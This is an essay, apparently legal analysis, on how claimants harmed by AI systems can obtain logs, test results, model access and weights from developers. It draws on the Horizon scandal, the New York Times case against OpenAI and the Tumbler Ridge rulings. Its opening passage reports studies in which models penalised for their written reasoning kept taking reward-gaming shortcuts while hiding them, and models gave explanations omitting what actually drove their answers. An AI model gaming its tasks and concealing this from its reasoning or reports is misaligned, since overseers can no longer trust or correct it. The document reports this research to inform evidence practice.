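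In October 2026 Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning during training. The penalty was for shortcuts, ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning on purpose, and that model also kept taking shortcuts while hiding its intention.

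Written reasoning can omit the real cause without any such penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it used one. Explanations that a model gives afterwards have the same weakness. In Lindsey's study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by an unusual internal method, but when asked how, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

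A witness who gave a false account could face questions about it under oath, but asking a model again produces more text with the same problem. The sentence about the patient's age is more useful as a suggestion for a test. The expert can rerun the case, changing only the age, to 74. If the rankings rise, the family have evidence that does not depend on the model's account of itself. They should also ask whether the developer ever penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since that would affect how far anyone should trust that reasoning.

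### Horizon: what the company knew

Proving that an engineer reported a fault in March and a manager ignored it requires evaluation data, error reports and emails. Nothing inside a model can show this. Dates and version numbers are crucial, because a test report finished after the man's death does not prove that the developer knew of the fault before he died.

The most important British example involved ordinary accounting software, the Horizon system that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible for any money that Horizon showed as missing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. In the previous 11 years there had been only 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon came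 into use.

More than 500 people, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in the Horizon software and how to deal with them. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing it. With the log and related fault reports, the claimants' expert could connect known errors to unexplained shortfalls in particular branches. In 2019 the High Court held that bugs had caused such shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Appeal judges later quashed dozens of convictions, and in May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of those that remained.

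A sub-postmaster with the whole source code would have needed years and a team of engineers to find those bugs, but they were described in plain language in the error log. An AI developer's closest equivalent is its record of complaints, failed tests and corrections. For the family in the triage case, a single entry such as "underrates chest pain in patients under 50" could be more useful than the weights.

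English law had made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer "was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary", as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Computer-Generated Evidence* that the presumption also applies in civil cases. If somebody produces contrary evidence, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked, but much of the evidence the sub-postmasters needed was in an error log they had never seen.

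The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025, and in 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing it with a rule that, if somebody reasonably challenges computer evidence, the court must be satisfied that it is reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, cited a minister's letter describing stricter rules abroad. Germany, for instance, requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in March because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

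Progress since then has been modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of making somebody prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts were meant to improve compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, so they would not abolish the presumption. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part on hearsay, where the committee had placed its proposal.

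In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. Rules about admitting evidence do not provide that access, so a defendant may win the right to challenge a record but lack the information needed to do so. Lord Beamish gave the example of Capture, a program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. The Post Office originally said it had no information about Capture, and campaigners had to work out how the program operated with help from people who came forward.

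The presumption may also be irrelevant to whether an AI model's output was right. The triage system could have been "operating correctly" in every technical sense, with no crash or corrupted file, when it ranked a dying man as low urgency. A court could presume that the log accurately records the ranking, which is often reasonable, without presuming that the ranking was medically sound. If a prosecutor relied on the presumption to show that the ranking was sound, and the nurse could not examine the test results, her trial would be hard to reconcile with *Yüksel Yalçınkaya*, where the defendant had no way to test the claim that only members of the organisation used ByLock.

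### Whether one kind of access can replace another

Cen, Ismael and Zheng identify seven asymmetries. Four concern evidence (the model, its data, the documentation and the logs) and three concern the means to analyse it (expertise, computing power and infrastructure). They argue that one form of access can often substitute for another. A party without the weights might manage with query access, enough computing power and good documentation. A developer that refuses to hand over a sensitive dataset might provide a representative sample instead. In their example, a publisher suspects that a model learned from its articles and wants to compare versions trained before and after those articles came out. If the developer can no longer run the old versions, it might offer to search its training data for passages from the articles. A judge can therefore give a claimant other forms of access without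 handing over the weights.

This works well for questions about a model's behaviour. If the triage family want to know how often the system underrates chest pain, they can get a good answer from 10,000 queries or from the developer's test results broken down by symptom. They do not need both, and the weights would add little. Even without the old version, the results that the developer recorded for it at the time might be enough.

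Replacing the system with a description of it is riskier. Cen, Ismael and Zheng point out that nearly identical methods can produce systems that behave differently. The earlier DNA program whose faults helped the defence in *Pickett* left some data out of its calculations. Independent reviewers found this only when they read the code, because neither the published method nor the documentation revealed it. A triage developer could accurately describe how it trained its model and still omit the choice that mattered, such as excluding patients with incomplete records.

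Two of the triage family's questions may depend on records that nothing can replace. If nobody kept the log, querying the model cannot establish what the nurse typed, although her testimony and the medical file may help. If the developer deleted its internal reports, tests on the model can show that a fault existed but not that anyone knew about it. Proof of that knowledge matters less under the Product Liability Directive than in a negligence claim.

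Expertise is also hard to replace. In a case with a small budget, paying an emergency physician and a statistician for a few weeks would probably do more for equality of arms than an order to hand over the model. These experts would first want the log and the dated test results. If the two conflicted, for example because the tests showed near-perfect performance on the symptoms in the log, the experts would have a specific reason to ask to query the model, and perhaps eventually to ask for the weights.

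## Whether courts can open the evidence and keep it confidential

Developers that object to handing over test results, logs or a model usually cite trade secrets, other people's privacy or cost. A judge can refuse access on these grounds, or allow it but limit who sees the evidence, where they see it, and how much they see.

### How courts limit access without refusing it

A confidentiality ring is a court-approved group of lawyers and experts who may see confidential material but may not pass it on. The developer marks a document as confidential, and the family can dispute the label. Members of the ring sign an undertaking before they receive the document, and the court can punish anyone who leaks it.

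Some rings exclude the parties themselves, which makes sense when the parties are competitors. The triage family do not build AI systems, and if they were excluded, their lawyer might have to advise them to drop the claim without being able to say why. In *OnePlus v Mitsubishi* (2020), a patent case, the English Court of Appeal said it would be exceptionally rare for a party's own staff to have no access to documents important at trial.

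A single leaked copy of a model's weights could be enough to do the damage, so a court can order that they be inspected on a computer with no internet connection. The developer or a neutral host loads the model onto the computer, and the family's expert runs tests on it. The expert takes away the results after somebody has checked that they contain no secrets. The expert could run the 1,500 queries needed to find a rare error without holding a copy of the model. But whoever controls the computer can slow the work down, and may be able to see what the expert is looking for.

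Sampling reduces both the cost and the number of strangers whose data the parties see, but the sample has to suit the question. If one emergency visit in twenty involves chest pain, and one in twenty of those patients is having a heart attack, a random sample of 10,000 visits would contain about 25 heart attacks. That is too few to distinguish a system that misses 3 per cent of them from one that misses 9 per cent. The family should ask for a sample of chest-pain visits instead.

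Anonymisation replaces names and other identifying details with codes, while redaction blacks out passages. Both can destroy evidence if software applies them mechanically. A program that removes every number from the triage logs would remove ages and blood pressures, but the family may need the ages if they suspect that the system underrated the man because of his age. Replacing exact ages with age bands would usually protect patients well enough. In a small town, where a date and a diagnosis might identify somebody, the court could also restrict the logs to a confidentiality ring.

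A judge can also read disputed documents alone before deciding whether the other side should have them, as the Czech judges did in *Regner*. This risks unfairness if the same judge decides the case. In *Edwards and Lewis v. the United Kingdom* (2004), two men claimed that undercover police had lured them into crime. The trial judges who rejected this claim had seen secret prosecution evidence that related, or may have related, to it. The European Court of Human Rights found both trials unfair because the defence could not respond to that evidence. Having a different judge review the material would avoid this problem.

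### *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*: searching the training data

A copyright case provides an unusually detailed record of these tools in use. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI models on its articles, and other publishers brought similar suits. Like the triage family, the publishers needed evidence that the developer held, though they had far more money to pursue it. Much of what follows comes from the publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), which gives only their side.

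In September 2024 OpenAI told the court in New York that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. It offered the publishers a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where they could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided. The court accepted this arrangement, and the publishers' lawyers and experts flew across the country to use the room. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress.

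The publishers searched the training data on virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results the publishers had stored on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its original folder structure and file names, and the publishers said they had to redo a week's work. In a letter to the court that month, they said their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data since 1 November. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the material on purpose.

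OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says that the newspaper asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the newspaper should not have used for storage. It also says that no data was lost and that the newspaper only had to rerun its searches.

On either account, OpenAI, the party under investigation, ran the computer on which the publishers worked. A neutral host, or even a nightly backup, would have made the accident trivial. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, an arrangement they had argued was more efficient.

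The parties also disagreed about the cost of querying the models. Ars Technica reported in late 2024 that OpenAI wanted to cap the publishers' queries at $15,000 worth, priced at its retail rates, while the *Times* estimated that it needed $800,000 worth. The triage family's tests would cost much less, since each is a few lines of text. But a developer should not be able to charge its opponent retail prices, which include a profit, to examine the product in dispute.

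### The chat logs

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it repeated their articles to users. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, including chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), who was handling pre-trial disputes in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where privacy laws might require deletion.

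Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the preservation order in place in June. He thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

Many people with no connection to the case lost control of their chats for several months. A preservation order in the triage case could cover only one version of the model, its settings and one hospital's logs, so the privacy objection would be much weaker.

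The publishers asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. The publishers accepted this as a first step, but OpenAI then objected to producing the whole sample. Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025 and on 2 December refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she held OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the chats were anonymised and covered by a protective order (a court order limiting the use of disclosed material). She also remarked that OpenAI had no good reason to anonymise the entire sample if it never meant to hand it over.

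Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he endorsed Wang's reliance on the limited size of the sample, the anonymisation and the protective order. OpenAI had cited a securities case about wiretapped telephone calls. According to the National Law Review, Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their messages to the company.

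That reasoning is less convincing for hospital patients. Someone with chest pain tells a nurse because they need help, and may not know that a company is keeping a record. The protections Stein relied on would still matter, but a European judge would have good reason to insist on stronger anonymisation.

OpenAI produced the chats in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. The motion quotes Wang calling the data "unusable" and the number of redactions "mind boggling". OpenAI called its redactions "intentionally robust".

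OpenAI had also replaced more than a million of the chats selected for the sample because it had kept deleting chats, according to the publishers, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online. If they are right, the sample would make copying look rarer than it was.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. The date matters, as the model version does in the triage case, because logs from after a fix are weak evidence of what happened before it. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes Wang's finding that OpenAI's designated witness had not been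 properly prepared and that his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

The court made the witness testify again in April. The publishers say he revealed that OpenAI had been able to search its training data and chats for their articles all along, and had already done so. On 9 July they asked the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats and by treating it as established that the logs showed, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" repetition of their articles. They also asked for an instruction to the jury and repayment of their costs.

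OpenAI denied blocking the publishers' access to evidence. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company described the motion as an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. In October, OpenAI used the disputed sample in its defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert had found only 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats.

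The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December 2026. If it grants the request to exclude the sample, OpenAI will be unable to rely on the figure of 24. If it refuses, the publishers will have to challenge that figure by showing what the sample left out.

The judges in New York accepted privacy as a reason to control access to the evidence, but not to refuse it. But the publishers first asked for this kind of evidence in early 2024, and by their count there were at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before the sanctions motion. A bereaved family could not pay for even a fraction of that litigation, so a right to see the evidence under confidentiality protections would help them little if the developer could dispute every step.

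### Tumbler Ridge: evidence the public may see

A court decides separately whether the parties may see evidence and whether the public may. Parties usually exchange documents in private under a protective order, but once they file a document in court, the public may have a claim to see it. This is why the publishers can accuse OpenAI of concealing its search capabilities in a sanctions motion, while most of what the witness said about those capabilities is blacked out in the public version.

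The difference between the parties' access to evidence and the public's was central to an order of 3 December 2026 in litigation over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them children. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the attacker had opened another. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs had seen the chat logs, but OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to keep them from the public.

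The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out the company's arguments and the judge's answers:

| OpenAI's argument | Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| British Columbia's privacy law protects the information | The reference was vague, and nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in over a month |
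| Publication could affect the police investigation | The police had not asked for secrecy |
| The US Stored Communications Act forbids disclosure of users' messages | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

She held that the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. A blanket request for secrecy was "particularly inappropriate" because journalists had already reported many of the conversations.

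Corley allowed only narrow redactions, including practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet about a proposal for filing those conversations under seal. She ordered the release of the rest on 8 December. The plaintiffs also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused because a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

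The refusal is the most debatable part of the ruling. The court could have examined ChatGPT's responses without publishing them, as it will with the weapons material. But if judges removed the most disturbing evidence from the record, the public would have trouble telling whether the company had acted responsibly.

Other rulings in the same federal district treat secrecy similarly. The *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from another copyright case, describes an "epidemic of oversealing" by both sides and explains that a company cannot keep a court record secret just because a protective order covers it.

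Regulators can seek evidence separately. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the attack, and that the company asked a court there to review the order. The families may not get access to the documents even if the commissioner obtains them.

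Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a public hearing, but it lets judges exclude the press and public for reasons that include the protection of private life. In *Z v. Finland* (1997), a woman's husband was on trial for exposing others to HIV. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that prosecutors could use her medical records as evidence, but held that opening the records to the public after ten years would violate her right to private life. A European judge could likewise give the triage family other patients' anonymised logs and forbid publication.

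Equality of arms depends on what the parties can see, so keeping the logs from the public would not in itself put the family at a disadvantage. Publication matters more to the next family to bring a claim, who could use a published test report to show that their claim was plausible.

Injury suits seem to have produced few, if any, published orders on a large model's weights or evaluation data, partly because cases settle. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. She told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had denied her access to his last messages, calling them trade secrets. She and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no trial over what the company knew about the risks.

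A child's own messages seem unlikely to be a trade secret, because they reveal almost nothing about how the model works. A confidentiality ring that included the mother would have protected whatever they did reveal.

### Trade secrets in European courts

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who decides whether a company's secret outweighs a person's need for information. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected the details of its method.

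The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. An expert with query access would try to find out something similar in the triage case.

The Court also decided that a company claiming the information contains a trade secret must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR did not allow this, because a state cannot settle the result in advance for every case.

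The triage family could not rely directly on this right, because the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, though states may make their own rules. If the man had survived, the developer might have argued that the nurse made the decision. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. Much would therefore depend on how often nurses overrode the ranking. An explanation of one ranking would also not include the developer's test results for other patients.

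The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet* is still a good model for other disclosure disputes. The family's lawyer could ask a judge to order the developer to give the court the disputed report and identify the secret passages, rather than rule on the developer's description of it. The judge might then find that only two pages of a forty-page report contain anything a competitor could use.

Article 9 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets rules for handling trade secrets in court cases. A party must give reasons for asking the court to treat information as confidential. If the court agrees, the lawyers, experts, witnesses and others who learn the secret may not use or disclose it, even after the case ends. The court can also limit who sees documents and attends hearings, and publish its judgment without the passages containing the secret.

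The directive also says that the group with access may be no larger than a fair trial requires, but must include at least one individual from each party as well as the parties' lawyers. The developer therefore could not insist on limiting access to lawyers and experts, because at least one member of the family would have to be included.

Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive covers lawsuits over stolen or misused secrets, so it does not automatically apply to a claim about a death. The Product Liability Directive separately requires states to let judges protect secrets when evidence is disclosed, and national law may go further. Since April 2025, German courts have been able to use Germany's version of the Article 9 protections in civil cases generally. That makes it harder for a developer to argue that a German court must choose between exposing a secret and refusing the evidence.

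### Getting evidence from a developer in the United States

Many of the largest developers keep their records in the United States, where a European court cannot easily enforce an order. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets a person involved in a foreign case ask an American court to order testimony, documents or other things for use in a proceeding before a foreign court. The triage family's lawyer would apply to the federal court in the district where the developer "resides or is found", which for a company based in San Francisco is the Northern District of California. If the judge agrees, the lawyer can serve a subpoena. The developer can then ask the judge to cancel or narrow it, or to add a protective order.

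The US Supreme Court said in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need not have started, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. The family could therefore apply before suing in Europe, when they cannot yet use Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive. They also do not have to prove that a European court could have ordered the same disclosure.

Even when an application meets the statute's conditions, the judge may refuse it. *Intel* lists several considerations:

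- If the developer is a party to the European case, the judge may think that the European court can order disclosure itself.
- The judge considers whether the foreign court would welcome American help.
- An application that tries to get around a foreign court's limits on evidence counts against the family, so they should not apply just after a European judge has refused the same request.
- The judge can reject or trim a request that is too intrusive or burdensome.

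These considerations can defeat a request that the statute allows, as happened with AMD's application. AMD wanted Intel's documents for a complaint to the European Commission, which told the Supreme Court that it did not want the US courts' help. The Supreme Court accepted AMD's reading of the statute, but the lower court then refused the whole request.

The procedure would suit the family best if they were suing only the hospital in Europe and needed the developer's records as evidence. A request for one version's chest-pain test results would have a fair chance. A request for query access is less likely to succeed because the statute refers to producing a "document or other thing", although American procedure lets parties test and sample things as well as copy them. The family would also have to pay an American lawyer. The procedure has not been available for private commercial arbitration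 abroad since a Supreme Court ruling in 2022.

### When the company that holds the evidence fails

All these methods depend on someone keeping the evidence, and a bankrupt company may not have the money or staff to do so. Character.AI, which had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot (November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the company's platform at auction for more than 32 million dollars, subject to court approval.

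In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said that user data would move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but messages that could prove a claim over harm to a child would stay with a company that is closing down. If the company deleted the messages to protect the children, a parent who had not yet sued could lose the main record of what the chatbot had said.

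Even data that passes to a buyer may not be safe. The buyer wants a working service and has little reason to keep retired models or old safety reports that could only help people suing its predecessor. It may also merge databases or change how long it keeps logs. The engineers who could explain the records may have left by the time anyone asks.

A bankruptcy court can deal with much of this before it approves a sale. It can require the buyer to keep certain records and give claimants access to them, and it can place anything the buyer does not take with a neutral custodian. The custodian could hold children's chats under seal and release them only to the child's family or by court order, which would address most of the privacy concern. The cost of storage is a poor reason to delete records, because keeping a terabyte, enough for many models, costs at most a few tens of dollars a month.

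Bankruptcy in the United States normally pauses lawsuits against the company, but a family should still ask the bankruptcy court straight away for a preservation order naming the model version, logs and test reports they need. After the sale, there may be nobody left at the old company to carry out the order.

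## What a disclosure order that restores parity would contain

Before writing a disclosure order, a judge has to decide which of the family's requests to grant. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, proposes making that decision with a three-part test built from existing American rules on relevance, proportionality and necessity.

### A three-part test for access

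The judge first compares what evidence each side has and how well each can analyse it. The request fails if the family could already prove their claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. The family in the triage case should pass this test, because they have little beyond a medical file and the developer's records could probably show whether the system underrates chest pain.

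The second step compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim. For a rejected job applicant who alleges discrimination, that might be query access to the screening system, the employer's instructions to it and a sample of applications. For the triage family, it would be the log and query access to the version that ranked the man. The request passes if:

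*B*(request) / *R*(request) ≥ *B*(baseline) / *R*(baseline)

*B* is the benefit to the claimant, meaning what they would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. *R* is the risk to the developer, which depends on how much it could lose and how likely the loss is. With invented figures, the triage case might look like this:

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the log and queries to the old version | €300,000 | 1% chance of losing €3 million = €30,000 | 10 |
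| Chest-pain test results | €200,000 | 1% chance of losing €500,000 = €5,000 | 40 |
| Weights | €5 million | 2% chance of losing €100 million = €2 million | 2.5 |

The family would get the test results but not the weights.

At the third step, the developer can propose an alternative, such as a secure room or a neutral expert. The judge may accept it only if it serves the claimant's purpose equally well and does not lower the ratio. A two-page summary of the test results might cut the risk to €1,000, but if the family could get something equally informative elsewhere for €20,000, the ratio would fall from 40 to 20. The developer can also withhold the evidence if it accepts an adverse inference. It cannot refuse disclosure on the separate ground of confidentiality, because confidentiality already counts as part of the risk.

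A weakness of this method is that it measures the benefit of access by what the access would cost to replace, not by how much it would help to prove the claim. If the model had cost €50 million to train and the risk stayed the same, the ratio for the weights would rise to 25 and the family would get them, even though the weights would be no more useful to them. The method also cannot value an engineer's email about chest pain, because nobody could recreate it at any price. Cen, Ismael and Zheng left the chance of proving the claim out of the benefit because nobody can know it in advance, and they rely on the third step to correct any excess. The developer would also supply most of the risk figures.

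The first step has a more serious gap. If the developer has deleted the old model and its logs, the family could not prove their claim even with everything the developer still holds, so the test would end there. Before applying the test, a judge should therefore order the developer to preserve the evidence. The judge should also treat the ratio as a way to organise the argument rather than as a calculation.

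The test also relies on American procedure, in which parties routinely demand evidence from each other before trial. A European judge needs a power under national law to order disclosure. The ELI-UNIDROIT *Model European Rules of Civil Procedure* (2021) are a useful template, written jointly by the European Law Institute and UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works on harmonising private law. The rules do not bind courts, but legislators can adopt them. They would let a claimant request evidence even before suing, if the claim is plausible and the request is necessary, precise and proportionate. As in the third step above, the developer could offer a less burdensome form of access if it was at least as effective.

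### The order in five stages

The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for a group of EU states, has a rule titled *Order to produce evidence*. It requires the court to specify the conditions, form and deadline for producing the evidence, and any sanction for failing to produce it. An order for the triage case could follow the same pattern. The deadlines below are illustrative, and the developer could rebut every presumption.

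| Stage | What the developer must do | Deadline | What the court presumes if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Keep the version that ranked the man, its settings and databases, the logs and the internal records; give a copy of the model to a neutral custodian | 48 hours | The same as for the stage that needed the missing item |
| 2. Incident record | Hand over everything the system received and returned for this patient | 14 days | The nurse entered the symptoms in the medical file |
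| 3. Tests and internal reports | Hand over the chest-pain results case by case, error reports, the change log and the reason for replacing the version | 6 weeks | The version missed more heart attacks than triage nurses do and, in a negligence claim, the developer knew |
| 4. Query access | Let the court's expert run agreed tests on the frozen version and pay for the computing | Weeks 8 to 12 | The version would often rank these symptoms as low urgency |
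| 5. Weights | Allow a supervised examination, if the judge orders one separately | Set at the time | The open question goes against the developer |

The freeze comes first because some evidence disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how fast it decays. The full text a model receives for one request is usually lost when the request ends, unless somebody logs it. The weights are much more stable, but the party first affected by an incident can seldom access them.

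Even logged material may not last. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) reported in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. If the hospital had a no-storage agreement, the only log might be its own, so the judge should address the freeze to the hospital too. The model rules would allow a freeze before the family sue, though the judge could then set a deadline for suing.

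The developer also has to preserve the right version. It can give the court a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The hash would show that nobody had changed the copy since then, but not that the hospital was using that version when the man died. Proving that would take what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the version, settings and data that produced it, which they list among the field's unsolved problems. As a partial check, the expert could re-enter several hundred logged cases from the same week. If the copy ranked 5 per cent of them as low urgency and the log showed 15 per cent, something about the copy or its setup would differ from what the hospital used.

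The incident record should include everything a useful log contains, any patient history the system looked up, and the system's settings. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the answer.

Without limits, the third stage could become the search through company files that business groups fear. The judge could limit it to chest pain, to the version involved and those just before and after it, and to messages from the year before the death, plus whatever explains the replacement. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each version that covers training data, training methods and the surrounding software. If the triage developer kept one, it might be the most useful short document in the case.

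A patent ruling offers a workable limit on who may see confidential material. According to Bardehle Pagenberg's *LD Milan, September 23, 2025, Order, UPC_CFI_342/2025*, the court gave access to the applicant's representatives, one outside technical adviser and one named person from the applicant company. In the triage case, that would mean the lawyer, the family's adviser and one relative.

Access to the weights comes last, and only if the earlier stages leave open a question that could decide the case. For instance, if the change records did not settle whether retraining could have fixed the fault, the expert could test this by retraining the model on the custodian's machine.

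### The expert's mandate and the parties' part in it

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) worked through realistic AI accidents and highlighted how hard an expert would find it to prove a defect, negligence or a causal link. The judge can make the work more manageable by asking narrower questions:

1. Is the frozen copy, with its settings, the system that ranked the man?
2. How often does it rank his recorded symptoms as low urgency, and which details change the result?
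3. How often does it miss heart attacks in patients with chest pain, compared with experienced triage nurses?
4. What do the tests leave uncertain?

The expert should not say whether the system was defective or the developer negligent, because *Mantovanelli* shows the danger of handing an expert the question the court has to answer. Under the model rules, the judge must tell both parties the expert's instructions, and either party can ask for changes. Experts may not delegate their task without permission, which would prevent the developer's engineers from running the tests for the expert.

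Each side could submit 15 test cases and the expert could add 10. Everyone would see all 40 before the first run. At 1,500 runs per case, which gives a good chance of catching a rare failure, the test would take 60,000 runs. Both sides' advisers would watch the runs and receive the complete results at the same time. They would then have three weeks to comment on a draft report, and the expert would have to answer their comments in the final version.

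The model rules also require a company to identify the people who took part directly in the events on its behalf, so that its opponent can question them in court. If the company fails to do so without good reason, the judge may draw conclusions from that. The triage developer would have to name whoever approved the old version and whoever decided to replace it. The family's lawyer would question them first, then the developer's lawyer, and the expert could ask technical questions with both lawyers present. The rule does not cover people who no longer represent the company, so the judge would have to call a former engineer as an ordinary witness. An engineer who might face prosecution could refuse to answer incriminating questions.

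### Who pays

Under the model rules, the party who requests evidence initially pays the cost of producing it, although the judge can reallocate that cost at the end of the case. The triage family might have to drop the case long before then. Article 6 imposes no general duty to provide legal aid, as legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms [ECHR]* notes, so outside cases like *Steel and Morris* the family could not count on the state to pay either.

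It would be fairer for the developer to pay for storing and retrieving its own records, because it decides how to organise them. The developer should also pay for the computing, at cost. The 60,000 queries would cost €600 at one cent each. If the family wanted more than the agreed 40 cases, they could pay for the extra runs, which would discourage excessive requests.

The expert would cost far more than the computing. Twenty-five working days at €1,000 a day, shared between a physician, a statistician and a software engineer, come to €25,000. Under the model rules, these fees are part of the costs of the case, and the judge may, but need not, make the party who asked for an expert pay in advance. The best solution is for the court or the legal aid fund to advance the money and recover it from the losing party. Where no such fund exists, the judge could ask the developer to advance it, if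 national law allows. The developer could fairly object that it would be financing a claim that may fail, so the judge should first make sure that the claim is plausible and should cap the amount.

### Which stages a judge could leave out

The freeze and the incident record meet the requirement in *Dombo* of a reasonable opportunity to present evidence. Without the freeze, there might be nothing left to disclose. A judge could leave out the incident record only if the parties already agreed on what the nurse typed and how the system responded.

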